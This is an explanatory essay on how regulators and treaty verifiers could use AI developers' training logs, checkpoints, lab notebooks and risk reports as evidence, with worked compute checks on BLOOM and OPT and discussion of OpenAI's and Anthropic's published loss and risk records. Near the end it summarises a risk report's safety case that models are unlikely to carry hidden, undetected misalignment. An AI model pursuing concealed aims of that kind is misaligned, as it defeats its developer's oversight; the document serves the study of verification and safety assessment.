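# Training Records and Risk Documents as Evidence of How an AI Model Was Trained

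## Training runs, Verifiers and the kinds of record

Training records are the files that an AI developer produces while it builds a model: logs of the data, configuration files, saved copies of the model, and working notes. Developers also write documents that analyse how dangerous the finished model might be. Regulators have begun to ask for both. Researchers who study possible AI treaties expect that states would have to exchange something similar, and in each case the party under inspection writes the evidence.

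On 24 August 2026 the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and many had published a thin one or none. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that the Commission wrote to developers that had not published the summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

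Suppose a regulator asks a developer what data went into a model and how much computing the training took. The developer sends a spreadsheet of data sources, a configuration file, a page with a figure for total compute and a folder of logs. The regulator can read all of it, but it all comes from the developer. What may the regulator conclude from it?

### What happens in a training run

The model behind a chatbot consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, the weights, which determine what output follows from a given input. At the start of training the weights are close to random and so is the output. Training changes them a little at a time. The software takes a batch of examples, say a few million words of text, and has the model predict each next word. It measures how wrong the predictions were and works out, for every weight, which direction of change would have made the error smaller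 (the gradient). Then it moves all the weights a small step that way:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient on this batch

The software repeats this with the next batch, thousands or millions of times. A training run is one such continuous process, restarts included.

Restarts are common because training uses thousands of chips and something often fails. Engineers therefore save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals. Under the update rule, anyone with enough chips who starts from one checkpoint and runs the same code on the same batches in the same order should get weights very close to the next checkpoint. Much of the technical work on checking records relies on this.

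Developers train AI models in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes pre-training as the stage that gives a model its broad base of information. Pre-training lasts weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the result. Engineers may train the model further on a chosen set of examples (supervised fine-tuning), or reward good outputs and penalise bad ones (reinforcement learning). The report finds that since January 2025, capability improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when the model is used. A record that covers only pre-training can therefore omit much of what made the model capable.

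The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. As a rule of thumb for common language models, the total is about six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. By this rule, training a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, put the largest run it knew of, for Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

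FLOP and chip time are different quantities, and a developer may have recorded only one of them. To convert, one needs the chip's peak speed and the fraction of that speed the run achieved:

chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) use a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second for Nvidia's H800 chip and assume a utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent in pre-training. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 such chips would take about 167 days at 35 per cent utilisation and about 390 days at 15 per cent. So even an accurate record of chip-hours, without a utilisation figure, leaves the size of the run uncertain by a factor of more than two.

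### Prover and Verifier

Regulators need training records because a visit to a data centre reveals little about the training done there. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that training a model for social benefit and training one for crime need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. He compares this to uranium enrichment, where the same type of centrifuge makes reactor fuel or bomb material depending on how long it runs and in what configuration. An inspector who wants to know which kind of training took place needs information from the run itself, which the developer holds.

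Shavit calls the party that checks compliance the Verifier and the party whose training is being checked the Prover. Both terms come from computer security. The Verifier may be a regulator, an auditor, another state or an international body, and the Prover may be a company or a government.

Shavit assumes that the Prover is a "covert adversary", a developer that may gain from breaking the rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. This excludes developers that openly defy the regulator and careless ones that break a rule and leave the proof in their own files. The assumption matters because, although real developers will often be careless or honest, a method of checking that works only on careless ones gives no assurance about those that plan ahead.

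The assumption also limits what a clean record is worth. A compliant developer will nearly always have one. What counts is how often a developer in breach could produce one too:

odds of compliance after reading = odds before × P(clean record if compliant) ÷ P(clean record if in breach)

Length and detail strengthen the record as evidence of compliance only to the extent that they make it harder to fake. Suppose the official starts with odds of nine to one in favour of compliance. If every cheat could write an equally clean record, the odds are still nine to one after a month of reading. If only one cheat in ten could do so, the odds rise to about ninety to one.

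### What a rule may depend on

Shavit lists properties of a run that a Verifier could in principle establish: total compute, the contents of the data, the training settings, and the model's scores on agreed tests. A rule can combine these, for instance by forbidding a model from exceeding a certain test score if it had more than a certain amount of reinforcement learning on writing code. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) add rules about precautions, such as regular tests for dangerous abilities during development, or filters on what a widely used model will accept and produce.

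| Fact | A rule that would depend on it | Where the developer's own record would be |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute | Report every run above a set number of FLOP | Configuration files, logs of chip use |
| Kinds of data | No code for attacking computer systems in the training text | Data provenance log |
| Training method | A limit on the share of steps that use reinforcement learning | Code and settings, lab notebook |
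| Test results | Stop training once the model passes a set score | Evaluation records |
| Safety steps taken | Train the model to refuse dangerous requests before release | Post-training logs, risk reports |

A data provenance log, also called a data usage log, records where training data came from, how the developer processed it and when the run used it. A lab notebook contains the team's dated working notes. Evaluation records and risk reports are types of risk analysis documentation, in which the developer makes its case for how dangerous the model is and describes what the developer has done about the danger. A training transcript is the most demanding record. It contains the data in order, the code and settings, and the checkpoints, and is complete enough for someone else to repeat parts of the run.

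Researchers were already asking AI developers for such material in 2020. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) complained that AI systems lacked traceable logs of how people had designed, built and operated them. They proposed audit trails modeled on flight data recorders, with standards bodies setting the requirements. They also noted that developers could already produce much of the raw material, including code changes and logs of training runs. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) still listed the verification of training data and of computing workloads as unsolved.

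Even a perfect record can show only that the developer followed a rule of this kind as written, and the rule may still miss the danger it is meant to catch. Baker and colleagues stress that one could verify beyond doubt that a run stayed under some number of operations and still not know whether the resulting model is safe.

### Declared and undeclared runs

A developer that answers the regulator's letter declares the model it trained and the data and compute it used. The official then has to find out whether the declared run matches that description and whether there was another run that the developer did not declare.

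Baker and colleagues adapted this division from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, and built their framework on it. If every declared use of large-scale computing complies with the rules and there is no undeclared use, then all use complies. They divide each half again. A declaration can be false, or it can be accurate and still reveal a breach, as when a developer openly lists prohibited biological sequence data and hopes no one will notice. An undeclared run can take place in a data centre the Verifier knows about or in one it doesn't.

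The division has an awkward consequence for anyone who relies on records. A Prover who wants to cheat will choose whichever route is least likely to lead to discovery, so a system of checks is about as good as its weakest part. Imagine that a Verifier would expose 95 per cent of false accounts of a declared run and 10 per cent of hidden runs. A sensible cheat hides the run, and the system catches one in ten. Raising the 95 to 99 changes nothing. (Baker and colleagues allow that a Prover might instead spread small violations over several routes, which complicates the arithmetic.)

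Later proposals separate checking declared training runs from detecting undeclared or forbidden work. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of enforcement ideas for international agreements, lists audits of declared training runs as a way to catch false declarations after the fact and, separately, monitoring of chip activity as a way to catch forbidden work while it runs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) covers only undeclared work inside a known computing cluster. Its method would record a fingerprint of all data entering and leaving the cluster, for later comparison with what the operator declared. It does not address hidden data centres or whether the declared work was allowed.

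The developer's files are mainly evidence about the declared training run. They may also contain signs of an undeclared one, such as a notebook that mentions a model missing from the declaration, or logs that cover only half the chips the company rents. But a covert adversary will have checked the files for such signs before handing them over.

### Integrity, accuracy and completeness

People who call a record "reliable" may mean any of three things. A record has integrity if nobody has altered it since it was written. It is accurate if it was true when written. It is complete if it leaves out nothing relevant. A record can easily have one of these properties without the others. For example, if an engineer types a false figure into a log and nobody alters it afterwards, the log has integrity but is inaccurate.

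A record is most likely to mislead an official when it is unaltered and true but incomplete. For example, a developer could hand over the full, genuine log of the run that produced its released model. Denain and Wu estimated the share of companies' research and development spending on compute that goes to final runs of this sort at 9.6 per cent for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 per cent for the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6 per cent for its competitor MiniMax. The rest paid for other work, such as smaller experiments, synthetic data generation and models that the companies never released. By their estimate, OpenAI spent about $500 million of a budget of about $5 billion on final runs, so the log would omit most of the work that the other $4.5 billion paid for.

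These are rough estimates of spending, with wide margins of error. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so the final run's share of operations is probably larger than its share of spending. But the difference would have to be very large for the log of one run to serve as a record of how the company used its chips.

Whether the gap matters depends on the rule. If the law limits the compute of the run behind a released model, the log covers the run that the law applies to. If the law bans training any model on a certain kind of data, the company could break it in a run missing from the log, even if everything in the log is accurate. A gap is also harder to find than an alteration or a false figure. Comparing a file with an earlier fingerprint of it can expose an alteration, and repeating part of the run can expose a false figure, but no test on a file will reveal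 a run that the file never mentioned. To find such a run, the Verifier needs another document, a witness, or a measurement of the hardware.

### Domestic regulators and rival states

How much of that other information a Verifier can get depends on its power over the Prover. A government has a lot of power over a company it supervises on its own territory. It can require the company to keep records, which Shavit notes governments already do for financial transactions, and it can impose civil and criminal penalties. In many countries a regulator or court can also issue a subpoena, an order to hand over documents or to testify, and then compare the training log with invoices and the engineers' recollections.

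The EU's position is close to this, even though many of the companies are based elsewhere. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and require corrective measures since 2 August 2026. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Euractiv reports that a company that ignores a formal request gets a second one, and after that risks a fine just for not responding.

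None of this applies to an agreement between rival states. The Prover may be the government, which controls the courts and police and has authority over the engineers who could contradict the record. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) assumes that some parties to such an agreement may try to continue forbidden work in secret, and treats searching for covert projects as a separate task from monitoring declared organisations and chips. A company can show its data and weights to its own regulator under legal protection, but even an honest state will not want to hand them to a rival, so the Verifier may have to judge a record it cannot freely read.

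States have accepted intrusive checks before. Shavit cites the START treaties, under which Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles at random in return for certainty that the United States was keeping to the same limits. Baker and colleagues point to a convention in nuclear inspection that would help here, under which a state that refuses to cooperate is presumed to be in breach. Penalties for a breach include sanctions, export controls and abandoning one's own compliance. These are blunter than fines and also harm the state that imposes them.

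A false record from a company also raises the question of whether its government knew, which seldom comes up in domestic oversight. Baker and colleagues suggest that host governments should have a duty to report violations. They argue that a government should normally notice a violation on its territory before foreign inspectors do, so its failure to report one could indicate that it was complicit.

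## What training logs, data provenance logs and lab notebooks show

Engineers keep most training records for their own use, because runs often fail and a team can't restart one properly without knowing which code, data and settings it used. A Verifier who asks for records is therefore mostly asking for copies of files that a competent developer already has. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists what a developer can record about a run: the datasets and sampling rules, the training code, the software environment, the settings, the type of chip, the start and end times, and fingerprints of the logs and outputs. The list omits the reasons for the team's decisions, which usually appear only in a lab notebook.

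| Record | Who or what writes it | What a Verifier could infer | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source list and licences | Data staff and lawyers | Where the data came from, and on what terms | How much of each source reached the model |
| Filtering and mixing records | Processing scripts, with thresholds that staff choose | What the developer removed, and each source's share | Unwanted material that the filters missed |
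| Data order | Data-loading software | Which examples the model saw at each step | Who or what produced the examples |
| Code versions and settings | Engineers, through version-control software | Training method, model size, planned length | Whether the run really used this version |
| Loss curve | Training software | Length of the run, restarts, sudden changes | The data behind the numbers |
| Checkpoints | Training software | What the model could do at that moment | What happened between two saves |
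| Cluster job logs | The scheduler, which assigns chips to jobs | Dates, number of chips, chip-hours | What the job computed |
| Experiment tracker | Tracking software that engineers connect to a run | Settings and results of many runs side by side | Runs that nobody connected or that someone deleted |
| Lab notebook | Researchers | Reasons, failures, abandoned plans | Whatever the writer did not think worth noting |

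Software writes most of these files, which protects them from human forgetfulness and wishful thinking, but they are not independent evidence because the developer runs the software. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, tried to fix this with a prototype platform that trains the model for the developer and itself records the input files, settings, software environment and results. They argue that nobody can guarantee the accuracy or completeness of model cards, the short public descriptions that developers write by hand. The platform's design prevents developers from running their own code on it. So far it handles only simple classification and regression tasks, which are much simpler than training a large language model.

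### Data: sources, filters and order

A data provenance log usually begins with a list of sources, such as a web crawl, code repositories and licensed books. A regulator can check the list for sources that the rules prohibit or that the developer had no licence for. The list shows little else about the training data, since one entry for "web crawl" may cover billions of pages, most of which the developer may have discarded.

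Filtering scripts can record what they removed, and a mixing file sets how often the training software draws on each source. These details matter because better data can greatly reduce the compute that training needs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han took a published model design and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on many combinations of the two, and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They found that better data had made training 12.0 times more compute-efficient, while better model design had made it 3.7 times more so. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, about one fifty-millionth of Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, so the ratio may be quite different for leading models. If it is even roughly right, a Verifier who knows a run's total compute but nothing about its filtering and mixing lacks much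 of what explains the model's capabilities.

To repeat a segment of the training, a Verifier needs to know the order of the data. The record of that order can be small, because the loading software shuffles the examples with a pseudo-random number generator that starts from a single number, the seed. Anyone with the same files, code and seed will get the same order. But the files must still exist unchanged, and a developer may have deleted some at a rights holder's request.

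The order a team planned may also differ from the one it used. BLOOM is a model with 176 billion weights that BigScience, an open collaboration of researchers, trained in 2022 on a French public supercomputer. According to the project's paper, *BLOOM* (2022), the team planned to train it on about 341 billion tokens. Other researchers then revised the scaling laws, the rules of thumb that relate a model's size and data to its performance, and their work suggested that models of this size needed more data. The team added 25 billion tokens of text the model had already seen. Anyone comparing the log with the original plan would find that training continued after the data had run out, and would need the team's explanation to understand why.

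Data records are weakest on synthetic data, which is text that another model wrote. A log can accurately list such a file, with its size and fingerprint, but omit which model wrote it and what instructions that model was given. Working backwards from the published model does not help much. Vandendriessche and colleagues note that a tool that compiles a record from a model's public files cannot detect processing the developer did not report.

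### Code, settings and loss curves

Settings files are dull to read, but a Verifier can calculate with them. The announcement that BigScience (2022) posted when training began gives BLOOM 70 layers and a width of 14,336 (the number of values the model uses to represent each token inside a layer). For a standard language model,

weights in the layers ≈ 12 × layers × width²

which comes to about 173 billion here. The table that converts BLOOM's vocabulary of 250,880 tokens into numbers adds 3.6 billion, so the total is 176 billion, as declared.

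The length of the run can be checked in the same way. BLOOM's final checkpoint came after about 95,000 steps, and each full-size batch held 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens. Multiplying these figures gives 398 billion tokens, about 32 billion more than the 366 billion in the paper. The totals differ because the run started with small batches and enlarged them over roughly the first 20 billion tokens, so the early steps used less text than the later ones. A Verifier who had only the final batch size could not explain this 9 per cent gap, but could do so in minutes with the launch script.

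The loss curve plots how badly the model predicts text as training goes on. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the tokens (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

loss = −average of ln(probability of the correct next token)

perplexity = e^loss

Lower is better for both. The loss usually falls steeply at first and then slowly. It may jump when training becomes unstable or when the team changes the data. Where engineers have gone back to an earlier checkpoint, the same steps appear twice.

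BigScience published BLOOM's figures while the run was under way. In May 2022 the model card gave a training loss of 2.0, a validation loss (measured on text kept out of training) of 2.2 and a perplexity of 8.9. BigScience's *Update training statistics* replaced these with 1.939, 2.061 and 7.045 for the final checkpoint, and the page's revision history still has both versions. Perplexity should equal e raised to the power of the loss. The May figures fit this, because e^2.2 is about 9.0, but the final perplexity matches neither the validation loss, which gives 7.85, nor the training loss, which gives 6.95. Perhaps someone copied the perplexity from a different step, or the software averaged over different batches. It would be unreasonable to suspect fraud, since the project put its raw logs online. Honest records contain small mismatches like this one, so a Verifier who treated each of them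 as a breach would make many false accusations.

A loss curve is only a column of numbers that anyone could type. A checkpoint is harder to fake because a Verifier can load it, run it on test questions and recalculate its loss. Several checkpoints from different points in the run allow a rough check of the whole curve. But checkpoints are large. At two bytes per weight, one copy of BLOOM's weights takes up about 350 gigabytes, and the extra data needed to resume training makes the file several times larger. Teams delete old checkpoints to save space, so a gap in the series is weak evidence of anything.

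### Restarts, failures and cluster logs

While training its 405-billion-weight Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or roughly one every three hours. Software automatically handled nearly all of them. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), a lecture based on runs on the laboratory's supercomputers, includes automatic restarts among the basic skills of training at this scale.

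The best-known account of such trouble comes from OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion weights that Meta released in 2022 along with the team's logbook. The accompanying paper, *OPT* (2022), reports at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones over two months on 992 chips. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood calculated from the logbook, in *OPT-175B*, that the job was running between 51.7 and 58.9 per cent of the time.

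These numbers give a Verifier some idea of what a genuine record looks like. A log covering two months on a thousand chips of that generation would be harder to believe if it showed no failures than if it showed a hundred. But the numbers also show that an honest run can leave much of its booked chip time unused. Two months on 992 chips is about 1.4 million chip-hours, and Lockwood estimates that between 590,000 and 690,000 of those did not go into running the job. An official who sees only that the developer booked the chips cannot tell whether they were idle or doing something undeclared during those hours.

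The scheduler's job log lists when each job started and stopped, which machines it used and who submitted it. The Verifier can use it to add up the chip-hours and look for jobs missing from the declaration. The log is weaker evidence of what a job did, because the job's description is whatever name the engineer typed.

Even accurate documents can give different chip counts for the same training run. BigScience's announcement says BLOOM was trained on 416 chips, while Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* gives 384. The project kept the other 32, in four machines of eight chips each, as spares to replace failed ones. A rule that required developers to report "the number of chips" would have to specify whether that meant all the chips reserved or only those training at any moment.

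### What a notebook adds

Restarts split a training record into branches. When training goes badly, the team may return to an earlier checkpoint, change a setting and continue from there. The record then contains two versions of the same steps, only one of which led to the final model. Experiment trackers show every branch with its settings and curves, but not why the team switched from one to another.

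The OPT team also recorded the intention behind each experiment next to its numbers in a logbook. According to the course notes *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, the researchers monitored the loss and other measurements live, saw major problems in run 11, their first full-scale attempt, and abandoned it for a new series, run 12. The final training involved several restarts with different settings. A Verifier with only the machine logs would see run 11 stop and run 12 begin, but might not know whether run 11 had failed or had produced a model the developer wanted to keep quiet about. The Verifier can test the explanation in the logbook against the loss curve, which should have gone wrong before the run stopped if the explanation is true.

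Notebooks are also the most likely place to find work that never led to a release. In *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, Meta AI wrote that the experiments before a final run can take ten times the resources of the run itself, and that most laboratories leave them out when they report a model's carbon footprint. Denain and Wu likewise estimate that only a small share of compute spending goes to final runs. Public records also tend to leave out unsuccessful work. In *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. One difficulty was that the contest's history contains only the ideas that worked.

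Lab notebooks are hard to compare because they have no fixed fields and use local jargon. One engineer might write a page about a crash that another would record as "node died again". A program can compare the loss curves of a hundred runs in seconds, but somebody who knows the field has to read the notebooks. Researchers may also write less candidly if they expect a regulator to read their notebooks, which would make the notebooks less useful as evidence.

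People also redact notebooks, sometimes inconsistently. Lockwood noticed that the main OPT logbook refers to the company that supplied the computers only as "CSP" (cloud service provider) or "cloud". In a second logbook, for the project's smaller baseline models, references to the same software tools contain "azure", the name of Microsoft's cloud service, instead of "cloud". This secret was harmless, but a Verifier who can read several records of the same work has a fair chance of recovering what the developer removed from one of them, or at least noticing that something is missing.

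BigScience kept both kinds of record and published them during training. Its researchers wrote chronicles of their experiments and findings, while software handled the raw data. The log for an earlier model with 13 billion weights went online once an hour, according to the project description on Ecosyste.ms. In BigScience's *tr11-176B-logs* (2022), the public log of the BLOOM run, a software account was uploading new data on 11 March 2022, the day training began, and BigScience's account was still doing so on 2 July. Outsiders could save copies during the run, so anyone who secretly changed the records later would be much more likely to be caught, even without the signed logs that security researchers propose.

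Records this full are rare, and the best-known ones are old. The public logbooks listed in ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024) date from 2021 to 2023. More recent examples come from projects set up to be open. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, has released its OLMo language models with the training data, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints. Marin, a project that began at Stanford University, documents its experiments more fully. Its researchers describe an experiment in a public post before they run it, so failed ideas are recorded too. Marin's account of training a model with 32 billion weights describes repeated jumps in the loss and several remedies that did not work, after which the researchers changed the model's architecture mid-run. Because of that change, the settings file from the end of the run would not accurately describe the first part.

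### Checking the figures against one another

A Verifier with several records can ask whether their numbers fit together. Suppose a developer declares a model with 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, using 6,000 chips for 30 days. By the rule of about six operations per weight per token, the run needed

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

If each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and the run achieved 40 per cent of it, each chip did 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Then

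6.3 × 10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 4.4 million chip-hours

and 6,000 chips supply that in a little over 30 days. The declaration holds together.

If the scheduler's log shows 6 million chip-hours, the developer may have achieved only 29 per cent of peak speed, or it may have used 1.6 million of them for something else. Both are plausible, since 29 per cent is within the range that Denain and Wu assume for pre-training. The training log can help the Verifier tell which happened, because it normally records a time for every step. Each chip would process about 950 tokens per second at 40 per cent of peak, and about 690 at 29 per cent. The Verifier can compare the logged speed with the speed of the same code in a short test on the same type of chip.

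BLOOM passes this check. Training its 176 billion weights on 366 billion tokens required about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Hugging Face gives the training time as three and a half months. On 384 chips, that is a little under a million chip-hours, so each chip averaged about 1.1 × 10^14 operations per second. This is 35 per cent of the peak for the chip BigScience used, Nvidia's A100, and is typical of a well-run project.

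The rule of six works for dense models, in which every weight takes part in processing every token. It goes wrong in several common situations:

- Many recent models are sparse, which means that each token passes through only some of the weights. The Verifier must count the active weights. For a model with 1 trillion weights of which 32 billion are active, using the total would overstate the compute about 31 times.
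- In reinforcement learning the model writes many attempts at a task, and the developer may discard most of them. Writing a token takes about two operations per weight, because there is no gradient to calculate, but the attempts can be very numerous, and a count of the tokens used for learning misses the discarded ones.
- Synthetic data shifts the cost to the model that wrote it. If a model with 400 billion active weights wrote 2 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens in the example, that took another 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter as much as the run itself.
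- To save memory, some training software calculates intermediate results twice. The chips then perform closer to eight operations per weight per token, although the model learns no more from them.

Reinforcement learning and synthetic data matter most here because developers now rely on both, and the simple rule gives too low a figure for each. To apply the check to a current model, a Verifier would need separate records for each stage of training and the logs of any model that generated synthetic data.

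Passing the check is modest evidence, because a covert adversary can do the same arithmetic and adjust its figures until they agree. The check is harder to pass with false figures when one of the numbers comes from somebody else. For example, BigScience did not own its supercomputer, so the operator would have had its own record of the chip-hours the project used.

### OpenAI's loss record

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to set shared safety standards. As a first step, he released a chart of the loss after pre-training for 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, plus one internal model, all measured on the same sample of the company's private code. OpenAI used private code because models score misleadingly well on text they have already seen.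 OpenAI staff quoted in Lockwood's notes *GPT 4.5* called the company's internal code its best test material because they know it is not public.

Two days later METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fitted two straight lines to the 13 points. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity fell by roughly 2 per cent a year before the break and 14 per cent a year after it. The second line covers only about nine months of releases, and the multiple depends on the fitting method. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range for the multiple as four to ten.

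Outsiders needed only a single column of figures to identify a sharp change in the pace of OpenAI's pre-training and date it to within a few months. This was possible because the column uses the same measure across four years. They could have learned almost nothing from the figure for any one of these models.

The column does not give a reason for the change, and readers have disagreed about the cause. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, and that when it solved the problem in early 2026, it gained two years of ordinary research progress at once and had spare computing capacity to use. On this reading, the break mostly reflects catching up, and the trend need not continue. gw did not claim to have proved this, but argued that METR should have treated it as the default explanation. OpenAI's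 other records could probably settle the question. Raschka wanted the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would show how much of the improvement came from larger runs. The team's notebooks would show when it tried to scale up and what went wrong.

Loss measured after pre-training also doesn't reflect later changes to a model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a later OpenAI model. The two had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied open-weight models, whose weights can be downloaded. Among those with equal loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, still rose over time at 52 per cent (range 35 to 75) of the rate for the best open-weight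 models. He was unsure whether this would hold for the leading companies' closed models. Conversely, Techkoll reports that METR found no break in the capability indices to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR tentatively suggests that models also differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which loss does not measure.

Some readers have doubted the measurements. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz relays a concern about tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o, and since the loss is an average per token, the losses of models that divide the same text differently can't be compared without a correction. He also mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is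 unlikely but notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small.

Anthropic has since published a similar record, a loss curve released on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan remarked that laboratories rarely share this kind of data. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. The two companies used different test data, so their loss levels cannot be compared.

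Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat its measurements, because OpenAI has not published the 13 checkpoints, the private code sample or the program that computed the scores. For now, there is still some reason to trust the figures. Pachocki writes that publishing them gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, and a company has little to gain if it accepts that disadvantage to publish invented numbers. This reason would weaken if developers agreed on common limits based on loss, as he proposes, because a developer close to a limit would benefit from reporting a higher loss than it had measured.

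## What risk analysis documents show about training

A training log shows a Verifier what a developer did to a model, but seldom how dangerous the developer thought the resulting model was. Developers record that judgement in separate risk analysis documents. Large companies first published these under their own policies, and several laws now require them.

### From safety framework to safety case

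A safety framework is a standing policy in which a company names the dangerous abilities it will look for and the precautions it will take if it finds them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability or progress at which stronger precautions begin. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises one from the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy. This threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect its models' overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research. It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs, explains the change.

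To find out whether a model is near a threshold, staff test it and keep evaluation records, which list the model version, the date, the tasks, the tools the model could use and the scores. The company then writes a risk report, arguing from these records how dangerous its models are and whether its precautions are enough. (A system card does a similar job for a single release, and EU rules use the name "model report".) The argument may take the form of a safety case, in which the company breaks a broad claim, such as "this model is safe to use inside the company", into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each.

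Because the documents build on one another, a change to the framework can change a risk report's conclusion even if the model stays the same. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists revised thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. A Verifier comparing two editions of the report therefore needs the version of the framework that applied to each.

Much of the August report is a safety case. One of its claims is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. (A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend.) Anthropic gives four arguments for this claim, based on its experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training processes, the processes it used to train these models, and an assessment of the models' behavior. Two of the arguments support only the conclusion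 that such misalignment is "unlikely", and the other two only that it is "somewhat unlikely".

To get from there to "very unlikely", the arguments must be at least partly independent. Suppose there are four arguments, each of which alone would cut the odds of hidden misalignment to a third. Together they would cut the odds 81-fold if they were independent, but perhaps little more than threefold if they all rested on the same observation.

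To assess a risk report's argument from the training processes, a reviewer needs to know what data and rewards the developer used in post-training. Those facts are in the provenance logs and settings files.

### Tracing one conclusion to its evidence

The August report also discusses the speed of Anthropic's own research. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company wrote that its Claude models produced a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases. It also wrote that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, which is Anthropic's threshold.

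Anthropic wrote a public and a private version of the report and gave METR the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. The central estimate of the acceleration factor in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

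The public sentence was consistent with the central estimate, but it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold and how unsure the company was. The gap of 0.03 was too small to be meaningful, because nobody can measure the quantity to within several tenths. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

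In the previous edition, from February, Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists the unpublished evidence behind that conclusion: internal tests of AI research skills, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how staff used the model. In its original review of the same section, METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one, and that the overall argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

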